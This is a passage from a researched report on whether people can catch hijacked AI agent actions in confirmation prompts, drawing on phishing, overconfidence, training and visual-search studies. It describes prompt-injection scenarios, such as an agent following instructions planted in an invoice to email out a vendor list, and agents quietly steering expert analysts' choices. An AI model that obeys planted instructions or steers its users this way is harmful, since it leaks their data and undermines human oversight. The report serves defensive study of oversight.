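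The scale nevertheless predicted behavior at the financial technology firm. Rozema and Davis had members of the firm's security staff rate 19 email templates, and employees each received one at random. The click rate was 7.0% for easy emails, 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones. The hard emails had both fewer cues and better fit than the easy ones, so the experiment can't separate the effects of cues and fit. With only 19 templates across three levels, one or two unusually tempting emails could also have noticeably changed a level's average. The results support the scale as a whole, but the evidence for fit still comes largely from the NIST staff's explanations.

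Most hijacked actions in confirmation prompts would probably fall in the scale's top row. The software lays out the prompt, so there are no missing logos or odd greetings, and a short description of an action leaves little room for mistakes. An attacker can also make the action fit what the user expects by choosing one close to the agent's task. NIST didn't design the scale for confirmation prompts, and nobody has checked whether its ratings would predict what users approve.

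### Phishing written by AI

Several of the cues on NIST's list depend on attackers writing badly. Rozema and Davis point out that generative AI can produce convincing phishing messages in large quantities without the usual mistakes, and they question whether the scale will remain useful. They leave it to future research whether training can help people recognize such messages.

A language model can remove spelling mistakes, contradictions, clumsy formatting and impersonal greetings. It can also tailor the premise to each recipient, which used to take attackers time. But it can't give the attacker the real company's domain or make a malicious link lead somewhere harmless. Even before such models were common, Canfield and colleagues considered the link's address the most reliable sign of phishing in their study's emails. Better writing should therefore do the most harm to people who judge a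 message by how it reads, like the five participants who never looked at the address bar.

The firm's click rates give a very rough idea of how much AI could increase clicks. If AI turned a typical easy email into a hard one, with fewer flaws and a better premise, the click rate would about double, from 7% to 15%. This projection is based on a training company's templates rather than on phishing emails written by AI.

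People who approve an agent's actions already face this situation, since a hijacked agent usually puts the attacker's request in its own fluent words.

### How an agent's user differs from a phishing target

Phishing results don't apply directly to confirmation prompts because the two situations differ in ways that affect recognition. The table compares them on five points. "Measured" means there is relevant experimental evidence, though no experiment directly compared phishing targets with agent users.

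| | Phishing target | Approver of an agent's action | Recognition by the approver | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the exchange | The attacker | The user | Harder if the action fits the task, easier if it clashes | Inferred |
| Available cues | Sender, links, wording, design | Details of one action in a standard layout | Harder for routine actions, easier for plainly destructive ones | Partly measured |
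| Trust in the source | Depends on the apparent sender | High, since the user chose the agent | Harder | Measured for phishing, inferred for agents |
| Frequency of requests | Many emails over a day | Sometimes dozens of prompts in one session | Harder | Partly measured |
| Possibility of checking | Often good, with no deadline | Often poor, while the task waits | Usually harder | Partly measured |

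Many of the NIST staff who left the phishing emails alone did so because they weren't expecting them. They remembered that they hadn't ordered anything, or saw that their phone showed no voicemail. An agent's user expects confirmation requests, so receiving one isn't a warning sign. The user has to compare the requested action with the task instead, which can reveal a hijacked action only if it clashes with the task.

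A well-built confirmation prompt gives an agent's user more reliable cues than a phishing page does, because it takes the recipient and file from the action itself, whereas the phisher controls nearly everything on the page. But accurate details help only users who know what those details should be, and people in both the browser game and the simulated bank often overlooked harmful details that looked ordinary.

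The best measurement of the effect of trust comes from an experiment by Jagatic and colleagues, which Dhamija and colleagues describe. The researchers used information from the internet to work out who was friends with whom at a university, then sent students phishing emails. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. People probably give an agent's requests at least some of the same benefit of the doubt, because the agent is a familiar tool that has usually been right before and there is no separate sender to distrust.

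Email users and coding agent users both see mostly harmless requests, but a coding agent can show dozens of similar prompts, while emails vary more in sender and subject. Anthropic's testers did worse later in a session, though repetition may not have been the only reason. No comparable figures exist for hijacked office agents, which may ask for confirmation far less often.

The largest practical difference between phishing emails and confirmation prompts may be how easily people can check them. A suspicious employee can look up a sender in the directory, call the supplier or leave the email until tomorrow. One participant in the website study opened a second browser window, typed in each company's address himself and compared the pages. He got 18 of 19 right, the highest score in the study. An agent's user can sometimes make similar checks, for example by looking up the accountant's address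 in the firm's own records. But the prompt often doesn't show which document led the agent to propose the action, and asking the agent for an explanation means relying on the hijacked system. This matters because, in the experiment with attacked agents, an alert helped much more when people could easily check the output.

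## Do confidence and expertise predict who notices?

A firm might tell its staff to approve an agent's request when they feel sure about it and to pass doubtful ones to a technical colleague. This works only if people feel less sure when they are wrong and the colleague notices what they miss.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists use "overconfidence" for three errors. Suppose the bookkeeper labels 20 requests as safe or malicious and says how sure she is of each answer.

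| How sure she is | Requests | Right answers if well calibrated | Her right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 5 |

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. The bookkeeper is 75% sure on average but gets only 12 of 20 right (60%), so she is too sure of her individual answers by 15 percentage points, which is called overprecision. If she guesses afterwards that she got 15 right, she also rates her overall accuracy too high, which is overestimation. If she wrongly believes she did better than her colleagues, that is overplacement, which can happen even if she knows her own score.

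Her confidence is still somewhat useful, because she is right more often when she feels surer. Researchers call this resolution, and the firm's policy depends mainly on it. A colleague who is 60% sure of every answer and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so his confidence doesn't help him decide which requests to pass on.

### Do people know when they are wrong?

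*Overconfidence in Phishing Email Detection* (Wang, Li and Rao, 2016) measured overprecision and overestimation in 600 American adults. Each participant judged 16 emails drawn at random from a pool of 50, some phishing and some genuine. They rated their confidence in each answer from 50% (a guess) to 100%, and at the end estimated how many they had got right.

On average, participants were 81% sure of their answers and right 67% of the time, which is 14 points of overprecision. Their estimates of their overall accuracy averaged 68%, almost exactly correct, but only because large errors in both directions canceled out. The standard deviation of the errors was 24 points, and people who gave themselves higher scores had barely done better than the rest (a correlation of 0.14).

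Confidence in single answers was a slightly better guide when comparing one person with another. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.27, which accounts for about 7% of the differences between people. People's belief beforehand that they could recognize phishing accounted for only 2.5%. These figures understate the link with skill, because 16 emails make a short test and luck alone would produce roughly 60% of the variation in scores. Correcting for that raises the 0.27 to about 0.4, which is still far too weak to justify choosing approvers by their confidence.

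The firm's policy depends on whether the same person feels less sure when wrong. Canfield and colleagues examined this in two email experiments with 250 participants in all. Participants were 85% sure on average and right 67% of the time. When they were 90% to 99% sure, they were right only 70% of the time. Unless they were completely certain, their accuracy barely changed with their confidence.

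The researchers also calculated each person's resolution, which averaged 0.03, compared with a maximum of about 0.22 at that level of accuracy. Even 0.03 may overstate the link between confidence and accuracy. Each person judged just 38 emails, which the researchers sorted into six bands of confidence, and someone whose confidence had no connection with accuracy would score up to about 0.03 by luck. People did do better when they were completely certain. Canfield and colleagues suggest that participants had learned a few reliable rules, such as that their bank never asks for account details by email.

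Average confidence was between about 80% and 90% for nearly every email, regardless of how many people it fooled. When people were 90% to 99% sure of their answer about a phishing email, they were wrong 44% of the time. This is partly because they tended to call emails legitimate, which concentrates their mistakes among the phishing ones. But the same tendency means a policy of passing on doubtful requests would fail, because people wouldn't doubt the well-disguised ones.

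In the study by Wang and colleagues, people who knew the companies in the emails were more confident but not significantly more accurate. A hijacked agent's request may well name a supplier the bookkeeper has dealt with for years, which could make the bookkeeper more confident without making them better at spotting the hijack. People who spent longer on the emails were more accurate, and their confidence rose less than their accuracy did. But participants chose how long to spend, so more careful people may have taken longer and also been better at the task.

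### Age, gender and experience

The role-play study *Who Falls for Phish?* found that women and the youngest adults were more vulnerable to phishing, but Wang and colleagues found that women judged emails more accurately than men and that age made no detectable difference. The findings on age may be compatible, because Wang and colleagues looked for a steady change with age among people aged 19 to 89, who averaged 52. They could easily have missed a weakness confined to the youngest adults.

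The findings on gender are harder to reconcile. The role-play measured what people would do with a message, while Wang and colleagues asked participants whether it was genuine, and people's answers to that question may not match what they would do. The two groups of participants also differed. Neither result is a good reason to choose approvers by gender.

Experience doesn't help much either, at least as these researchers measured it. Neither education, the number of emails people received each day, how often they shopped or banked online, nor past identity theft predicted accuracy in the study by Wang and colleagues. But the same three researchers found in another analysis that online shopping and banking affected resolution, as did having fallen for phishing before. *An Examination of the Calibration and Resolution Skills in Phishing Email Detection* (Li, Wang and Rao, 2016) concludes that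 calibration depends mostly on the task, such as how familiar the emails are, while resolution also depends on the person. Experience might therefore help people know when to doubt their answers without making more of those answers right.

Years of using email teach people little about spotting phishing, possibly because the damage from trusting a phishing email may appear months later or on someone else's computer, so they may never connect it with the message. A user who approves an agent's hijacked action may also never find out that it was hijacked.

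### Computing skill and knowledge of attacks

Measures of experience mostly capture how much people use computers, not whether they know how an attack works. People can learn that a fake website's address can give it away without knowing how to program, while a good programmer may not know that an agent can follow instructions written in an invoice. This may be why neither technical work nor confidence was associated with better noticing in the experiment with attacked agents, *Are You Sure?* (2026), though an IT job is only a rough indication of what someone knows about prompt injection.

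Knowing how attacks work isn't always enough to recognize one. Rao, a cybersecurity researcher who co-wrote both of the 2016 studies, nearly fell for an email that year that appeared to come from UPS and reported a problem with a package. He had recently sent one, according to Technology Decisions' *Phishers rely on overconfidence, study shows*, so the email fit what he was expecting, even though he certainly knew about fake delivery notices.

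### Experts checking an agent's work

Subject knowledge should help most when the reviewer has to find a mistake in that subject. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* with 20 professionals at a large technology company. They classified eight as experts and 12 as novices, based on self-rated skill and experience in data science. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using a coding agent.

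The data didn't record who had left, as stated in the instructions. By default, the agent made up the missing answers from the same columns it then used to predict them. The resulting model looked more than 90% accurate, but only because it had learned the rule the agent used to make up the answers.

Fifteen participants built a working model. Eleven of the models had this flaw, and none of the people who built them noticed it. Ma and colleagues report that 67% of the experts (four of six) and 78% of the novices (seven of nine) missed it. But the two novices with sound models showed no sign of understanding the problem, so it is fairer to compare how many people recognized it, which was two of the six experts and none of the nine novices. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

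Only four of the eight experts used their expertise to question the agent's work, and no novice questioned it. One of the other four experts handed the task to several agents and ran out of time before looking at the result. "I don't verify thousands of lines of code," the participant said. Checking also slowed people down. Those who understood their work well had finished 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others.

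Confidence was a poor predictor of quality here too. Participants who trusted AI more beforehand were much more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but their work was no better. Seven of the 12 novices were also less involved in supervising the agent than they had said they would be, and none was more involved.

Participants then reviewed another analysis without an agent. More than half caught most of the mistakes that were clear from the text, such as leaving out everyone who didn't use the product being studied. Almost nobody caught mistakes that required comparing a claim with the numbers behind it. For example, none of the 20 participants noticed the mistake when the analysis reported a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Checking a recipient's address against the firm's records is easier than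 interpreting a correlation, but it also requires looking beyond the text of the request.

Experts also tend to go along with an agent when there is no mistake to find. In the trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice program for farms. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options, and a coin flip decided which option the agent argued for. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports that the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, and only 15% of them mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

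Experience and self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026). But a trial with 50 people could easily miss a moderate effect of experience, and nearly a third of the analysts had worked in the field for two years or less, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

Siding with the agent wasn't an error in this trial, so the 86% isn't a miss rate, and these analysts might well have refused a harmful action. Relying on the agent may also have been sensible, since IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. But the four choices alone predicted 82% of the analysts' final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. An attacker who controlled the agent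 could therefore influence an expert's conclusion without proposing anything that looks wrong.

### Should experts approve an agent's actions?

Laypeople can't understand many of the actions that coding agents propose. To someone who has never used a command line, `rm -rf dist/` looks as cryptic as a command that wipes the disk, so they can only trust the agent or refuse everything. A programmer can tell the two commands apart, and can open the script behind `npm run analyze` to see where it sends data. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programming skill helped people fix silent errors. The two experts who recognized the flawed model are weaker evidence that knowledge helps.

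But an approver also has to know whether the user wanted the action. A colleague from IT could tell the bookkeeper that an address belongs to a newly registered domain without knowing whether she had meant to send the vendor list to anyone. Expertise should therefore help most with shell commands, and least with emails and payments that would be proper if the user had asked for them.

Expert attention is also scarce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even non-technical employees there would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Approval requests are a small part of that output, but an expert who reviewed them for a whole department would still have a lot to read and would know little about most of the tasks.

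None of these studies, including Anthropic's study of professional testers, compares people who can read shell commands with people who can't on the same confirmation prompts. A better experiment would test each participant's ability to read commands instead of relying on job titles or self-ratings, then teach a random half of the participants how prompt injection works. Everyone would do real work with an agent and see one attack among many harmless requests. Some participants would see a command that was visibly dangerous, while others would see an action that was wrong only because they hadn't asked for it.

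If skilled readers rejected more attacks without rejecting more harmless requests, that would support having experts approve agents' actions. If the lesson on prompt injection made the difference instead, firms should choose approvers for what they know about attacks. If unskilled readers caught 14% of the attacks, about the same as Anthropic's testers, and skilled readers caught 25%, the researchers would need roughly 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need the same number again for each kind of attack they wanted to examine separately.

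## How much does training improve recognition?

A firm can try to teach approvers about attacks instead of choosing people who already know about them. Many organizations give phishing training, and several have measured its results in trials with thousands of employees.

The training usually takes one of three forms. Annual courses are mostly videos and short quizzes, and many employers run them because a regulator or insurer expects it. Embedded lessons are pages that explain the mistake to someone who has just clicked the link in a simulated phishing email. In interactive exercises, people practice, for example by finding the warning signs in a sample email, either during a course or after a click.

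### The large field trials

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organization randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent everyone one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. In four groups, anyone who clicked saw a lesson, either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

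Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the groups that had lessons. After adjusting for differences between emails and months, Ho and colleagues found that the lessons lowered the odds of a click by 9.5% (95% confidence interval, 5% to 14%). The lessons almost certainly helped, but the choice of email mattered far more. On the most successful email, about vacation policy, the lessons reduced clicks by only 0.3 percentage points.

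The same employees also had to take an annual course, which came due at different times of the year. Nobody was exempt, so there was no control group. Instead, the researchers compared employees who had just taken the course with those who had taken it months before. Both groups clicked about equally often, as did employees who were overdue. This comparison would miss a benefit that lasts for years, but in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, the benefit of a course disappeared within one to five months.

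*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found the opposite at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A random half saw a lesson whenever they fell for one by entering a password or letting an attached document run its macros (small built-in programs). That half fell for 2,730 emails, and the other half fell for 2,155. If the halves were equal in size, that is 4.6% and 3.7% of the emails, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

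Rozema and Davis's test of the NIST Phish Scale at a financial technology firm was also a trial of training. The firm randomly assigned 6,023 employees to a video course with a quiz and 6,026 to the same course plus interactive exercises. Another 462 got no training until afterwards. The simulated phishing emails followed within three months, and 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

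| Organization | People | What the researchers counted | Without training | With training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health system | 19,789 | Clicks | 13.8% | 12.0% | −1.7 points |
| Logistics and finance company | 14,733 | Passwords entered or macros enabled | 3.7% | 4.6% | +1.0 point |
| Financial technology firm | 12,511 | Clicks | 9.8% | 10.5% | +0.7 points |

(The differences come from unrounded figures where these were available.)

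Rozema and Davis conclude that the training was ineffective, but their untrained group was small. The 95% confidence interval for the training's effect on the click rate runs from about 2 points lower to 3.5 points higher, so the firm's training could have worked as well as the health system's.

Training may also have helped with difficult emails. It seemed to increase clicks on easy emails and reduce them on hard ones, and the two effects differed by more than nine points. If that is right, training could help approvers, because most hijacked actions would probably count as hard to spot. But if the firm spread the emails evenly, only about 170 untrained people would have received a hard one, and it's difficult to see why a course would make people worse at spotting easy ones.

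### Can a lesson backfire?

A lesson shown after a mistake can only affect what people do next, so any harm should show most clearly in repeated mistakes. At the logistics and finance company, 801 people (about 10.9%) in the half with lessons clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 (about 8.8%) in the other half.

Lain and colleagues suspect that the lesson gave people a false sense of security. Among questionnaire respondents who remembered the page, 43% said it had made them feel safe and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. This evidence is weak because only 151 of the 1,000 employees approached completed the questionnaire. But in the experiment with attacked agents, some people who saw an alert and still missed the attack also felt safer afterwards.

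*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 university employees who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for people who hadn't. Much of that gap exists because some people are always more likely to click. After adjusting for this in two ways, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing a lesson raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

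These records can't show that the lessons did harm, because everyone who clicked also got a lesson. The lessons may have failed to help, and any lasting difference between people that the adjustments missed would look like harm from the lessons. The increase nearly vanished after lessons that were framed around emotions or mental shortcuts and also urged people to report suspicious mail. This pattern is worth testing, but the university didn't assign the designs at random, and there were only 17 campaigns.

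The randomized trials are better evidence, but their results conflict. A lesson can probably backfire in some workplaces, though the health system's results show that it doesn't always.

### Why did earlier studies look better?

Embedded training owes much of its popularity to Kumaraguru and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who developed and tested it in the late 2000s. The university's CyLab Usable Privacy and Security Laboratory reported in summary slides that people who received embedded lessons made better decisions than people sent ordinary security notices, and remembered the lessons a week later. At a Portuguese internet provider, people did better two days after the lesson than before it, and still did about as well after seven days. In a later trial with 515 people, the researchers found a benefit after 28 days.

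The laboratory also reported that training didn't make people reject more legitimate messages. If so, training improved participants' sensitivity (d′) and didn't merely make them more suspicious. The large field trials have no false-alarm rates, so they can't separate better sensitivity from greater suspicion. Even the small benefit at the health system could be partly due to greater caution.

Volunteers in a laboratory also pay attention to the lesson. Ho and colleagues cite one study in which people spent 15 minutes on training. At the health system, more than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and employees finished only 24% of them. About 10% of employees clicked in a typical campaign, so only two or three in a hundred completed a lesson.

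Some early field studies, including work by Kumaraguru and colleagues, compared people's results over time without an untrained control group. If the later emails happen to be easier to recognize, people will seem to have learned something even if the training was useless. Click rates can differ more than tenfold between two emails, so this apparent benefit could easily be large.

Prior training may also explain some of the disagreement. The health system's control group took the compulsory annual course, so the trial measured the effect of extra lessons on people who had already heard the basic advice. Fewer people had heard it in the 2000s, so a first lesson could have helped more then. None of these trials tested this explanation.

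Training also shows larger effects on tests of knowledge than on tests of behavior. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of many kinds of security training. It reported effects as d, the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations (not the sensitivity measure d′). The average d was 1.02 for knowledge, attitudes and similar outcomes, and 0.36 for behavior, with a 95% confidence interval for behavior from −0.09 to 0.80.

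If 10% of untrained people click on an email, a d of 1.02 would reduce that to about 1% in the bell-curve model, and a d of 0.36 would reduce it to about 5%. The health system's result corresponds to a d of less than 0.1.

Prümmer and colleagues' confidence interval includes both no benefit and a large one, so their conclusion that current training shows "a clear inability" to change behavior is too strong. In the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, Prümmer explains that some of the 33 studies of behavior relied on people's own accounts, and that the search for studies ended in August 2023. The later results from the health system and the financial technology firm, however, make a large benefit from ordinary workplace training unlikely.

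The choice of statistic can make the same effect look large or small. The health system's lessons lowered the average click rate by 1.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of about 12%. *A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* therefore looks at the risk that remains after training. In the 26 studies it covers, often more than 10% of people still fell for phishing, although that figure also depends on the difficulty of the emails.

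### Who finishes the lesson?

Employees at the health system who had finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than employees who had seen one but not finished it. The training may not have caused this difference, because the people who finished may have been more careful to begin with.

Ho and colleagues argue against the explanation that careful people both finish lessons and click less. If this explanation were right, people who completed more pages of advice should also have clicked less, but each additional page completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of a later click.

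The argument is reasonable but not decisive. People completed the exercises, which required answering every question, less often than the pages, which only required scrolling to the end and pressing a button. Those who completed the exercises may therefore have been unusually conscientious, and Ho and colleagues accept that the exercises might do less for everybody else. To settle this, an employer would have to require a random half of its staff to finish the exercise, then compare everyone in the two halves, including anyone who didn't comply.

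### A lesson or a reminder?

The lessons at the health system seem to have reduced clicking by more than the effort people put into them can explain. Only people who had already clicked had seen a lesson, and after the first month they accounted for a bit under half of the clicks in the groups with lessons. To produce the overall drop, they must have clicked roughly a fifth less than they would have otherwise. But they had finished only about a quarter of their lessons, and finishing even an interactive one was associated with a reduction of just 19%. Much of the benefit probably came from finding out that they had been fooled.

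Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of the reminder. They studied 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who each received three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some people who entered a password saw a lesson at once, and others got an email about it the next morning. A third group got no lesson after a first mistake, only an email, copied to their manager, warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. The control group received no follow-up.

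| After entering a password | People who did so at least once | Did so for two emails | Did so for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Lesson at once | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Lesson the next day | 146 | 13.7% | 0% |
| Warning about compulsory training | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The warning worked at least as well as the immediate lesson, although it taught people nothing about recognizing phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works mainly as a reminder. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the warning was also a threat. Employees may have been more careful because their manager knew.

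The table also makes the immediate lesson look better than it was. Ten people in the control group fell for all three emails, compared with one person in the lesson group, but more people in the lesson group fell for at least one. Both groups entered passwords in response to about 12% of the emails they received.

In interviews with 25 employees, nearly everyone who had seen the lesson said they hadn't gone through it. The few who had read it already knew the advice. People blamed the amount of email they had to deal with, and one said, "You just click: Next, next, next". Some mistook the lesson for a security system that had stopped a real attack, which fits the explanation for why lessons backfired in the earlier trial.

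If lessons are mostly reminders, how often people receive them should matter. The results of the three trials fit this idea, but the trials are too few and differed in too many other ways to establish a pattern. Employees received emails about every two weeks at the Swiss company and once a month at the health system, and there was some evidence of a benefit at both. At the logistics and finance company, where lessons did harm, the emails came almost two months apart on average.

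### One report can protect many people

Supporters of training can reply that click rates don't measure its main benefit, which is that employees who recognize a phishing email can report it. The security team can then delete the email from everyone else's inbox. A firm where 10% of people click may still be well protected if someone reports the attack early enough.

Reporting worked well at the logistics and finance company, which had added a report button to its email program. Employees kept using the button throughout the 15 months. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. In the last five months, employees' reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. Software sorted most of the reports, so the security staff had to judge only one or two a day.

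Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker targeted 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report the email, and at least one report would very likely arrive within five minutes. The five-minute estimate is a little optimistic if only eight employees report the email. If each report independently has a 10% chance of arriving that quickly, the chance of at least one is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

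Whether training makes people report more is much less clear. At the financial technology firm, 9.7% of trained employees and 8.9% of the others reported the email, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Does Phishing Training Work?* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), a poster that appears to describe an earlier stage of the same study, gave a 37% increase in reporting from interactive training. In the full results, the increase was about 11% in relative terms, or one percentage point. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing a lesson raised later reporting by 0.8 percentage points. The Swiss company promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting phishing, but they reported no more than anyone else.

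Training also did not clearly make the first report come sooner. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for nine of the 17 emails that drew both. The share was 75% among people who had taken only the course, 67% among the untrained and 29% among those who had also done the exercises. With so few emails, these differences mean little. A firm can get most of the benefit of reporting by providing an easy-to-use report button and acting on reports quickly, whether or not it trains its staff.

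### What would training do for an agent's approver?

If the bookkeeper approves the hijacked email, the vendor list leaves the firm at once, and a colleague who reports the email five minutes later can't bring it back. When someone types a password into a fake site, the security team can sometimes reset the password in time. Some approvals also leave time for a correction, such as a payment the bank holds until the next day, but sending a file usually doesn't.

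Her report could still protect others. An attacker may email the same instructions to many people, and if one approver recognizes and reports the attack, the firm can remove the email before other agents read it. But she would have to identify the attack, not just reject the action. A firm could instead have its software forward every rejection to the security team, but nearly all the rejected requests would be harmless, so the firm would need automatic sorting like the logistics company's. If the attacker wrote the instructions for a single firm's bookkeeper, there may be nobody else at risk.

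None of these phishing trials involved agents, and none of the agent experiments discussed so far trained people to reject hijacked actions and then measured their later decisions. People who noticed an attack on their agent said they would be more careful in future, but intentions are among the outcomes that training changes most easily. The closest behavioral evidence comes from the programmers who improved after learning how they had done on earlier tasks. Their improvement lasted at least until the end of the session, but it was in handling ordinary coding errors rather than attacks.

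Training may help approvers more than phishing training helps employees. Office workers have heard for years that they shouldn't click on strange links, but many people who use agents may not know that an agent can follow instructions written in an invoice, and a first lesson could teach them this. A firm could also require approvers to finish the lesson, since there are fewer of them than people with email.

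But the Swiss employees didn't lack knowledge, and approvers also have to decide quickly while busy with something else. Training can teach the bookkeeper to compare each action with what she asked for, but not whether the address in front of her belongs to the supplier.

If lessons reduced approvers' odds of a mistake by as little as they did at the health system, the share of dangerous commands blocked would rise from the 13.6% seen among Anthropic's testers to only about 14.8%. A trial would need around 13,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If lessons had the average effect on behavior found in the meta-analysis, the share would rise to about 23%, and some 260 people per group would be enough. A trial of that size is affordable. To be informative, it should test people weeks after the lesson and measure their false-alarm rate.

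## What do rarity and repetition do to attention?

Even an approver who knows what an attack looks like may miss one because attacks are rary, or because the prompt looks like the fifty she has already approved that day. Rarity and repetition usually occur together, since someone who sees few attacks sees mostly harmless prompts, but either can occur alone. A manager who approves three payments a week sees few prompts, yet may go years without seeing a fraudulent one. Players of the browser game saw one command after another, but about a third were threats.

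### Searching for something that is seldom there

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the images or fewer.

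People may also miss one kind of target because it is rare, even if they often find others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game where players searched for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so unfamiliarity probably explains part of the gap. An attack on an agent would usually be rare and unfamiliar. A bookkeeper who regularly rejects her agent's unnecessary purchases might still get no practice at spotting a request that an attacker planted in an invoice.

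### Do people see less, or suspect less?

A higher miss rate could reflect lower sensitivity (d′) or a change in response bias (c). *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) tested this by changing the share of targets during the experiment. As targets became rarer, people became more likely to answer that no target was present and gave up sooner on images without one, but their sensitivity stayed the same. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) likewise notes that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms.

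Part of the effect is therefore reasonable, because a person should reject fewer doubtful requests when attacks are rarer. Giving up the search early is more worrying. The bookkeeper can read a recipient and a file name at a glance, but a programmer reviewing 200 lines of changed code may stop before reaching the harmful one.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In prevalence-induced concept change, people start to count doubtful cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. Which effect occurs seems to depend partly on feedback. People who learn whether each answer was right tend to report rare targets less readily, while people who don't may report them more readily. Users of agents get uneven feedback, because a needless rejection delays the work immediately while an approved attack may never be discovered. This should push them towards approving, though that is an inference from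 laboratory tasks.

### Rare phishing emails

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) looked for the same effect in simulated office work. Each participant handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so a drop in prevalence from 20% to 5% would lower accuracy about as much as a drop from 4% to 1%.

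Three points are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the sample was small. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports 33 students. If the groups were equal, the result for the lowest rate, 1%, depends on about 33 attacks, three for each of 11 people.

Later experiments disagree about whether rarity matters for email. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found that low prevalence can reduce sensitivity, not just people's readiness to report phishing, but their participants were close to guessing in all three experiments. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, used real emails at rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%, and found no significant difference in sensitivity, response bias or misses. An experiment like this could easily fail to detect a real effect, because miss rates are very imprecise when each person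 sees only a few phishing emails. Still, the evidence is clearly weaker for email than for pictures.

How much rarity matters may depend on speed. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) had 24 people watch a scrolling list of internet addresses for 40 minutes and press a key whenever the newest entry matched an older one. The table gives the share of matches they detected.

| | Matches in 5% of updates | Matches in 20% of updates |
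|---|---|---|
| 8 updates a minute | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| 16 updates a minute | 55.7% | 77.2% |

Rarity made almost no difference at the slow pace but a large difference at the fast pace, although with six people in each group this contrast just missed statistical significance. Detection also fell from about 80% to 69% in the last ten minutes. At the fast pace, people had under four seconds per update. Yan's participants took about eight seconds to judge each action by their assistant, but a programmer clicking through routine prompts may well be faster.

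Researchers have struggled to undo the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also raised false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for rare letters, with test images containing known targets mixed in, and received feedback afterwards. They then missed fewer rare letters, but mainly the kind used in the test images. By analogy, a firm that plants fake requests to send out vendor lists by email might make its staff better at spotting those requests without helping them notice an altered bank account.

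### When software removes most of the attacks

Sawyer and Hancock warn of a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks software stops, the more likely people are to miss the rest. But better software still helps overall. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them malicious, and a person who reviews them all rejects 60% of the attacks, so four get through. If software blocks nine of the ten attacks beforehand, at most one gets through, even if the person stops paying attention.

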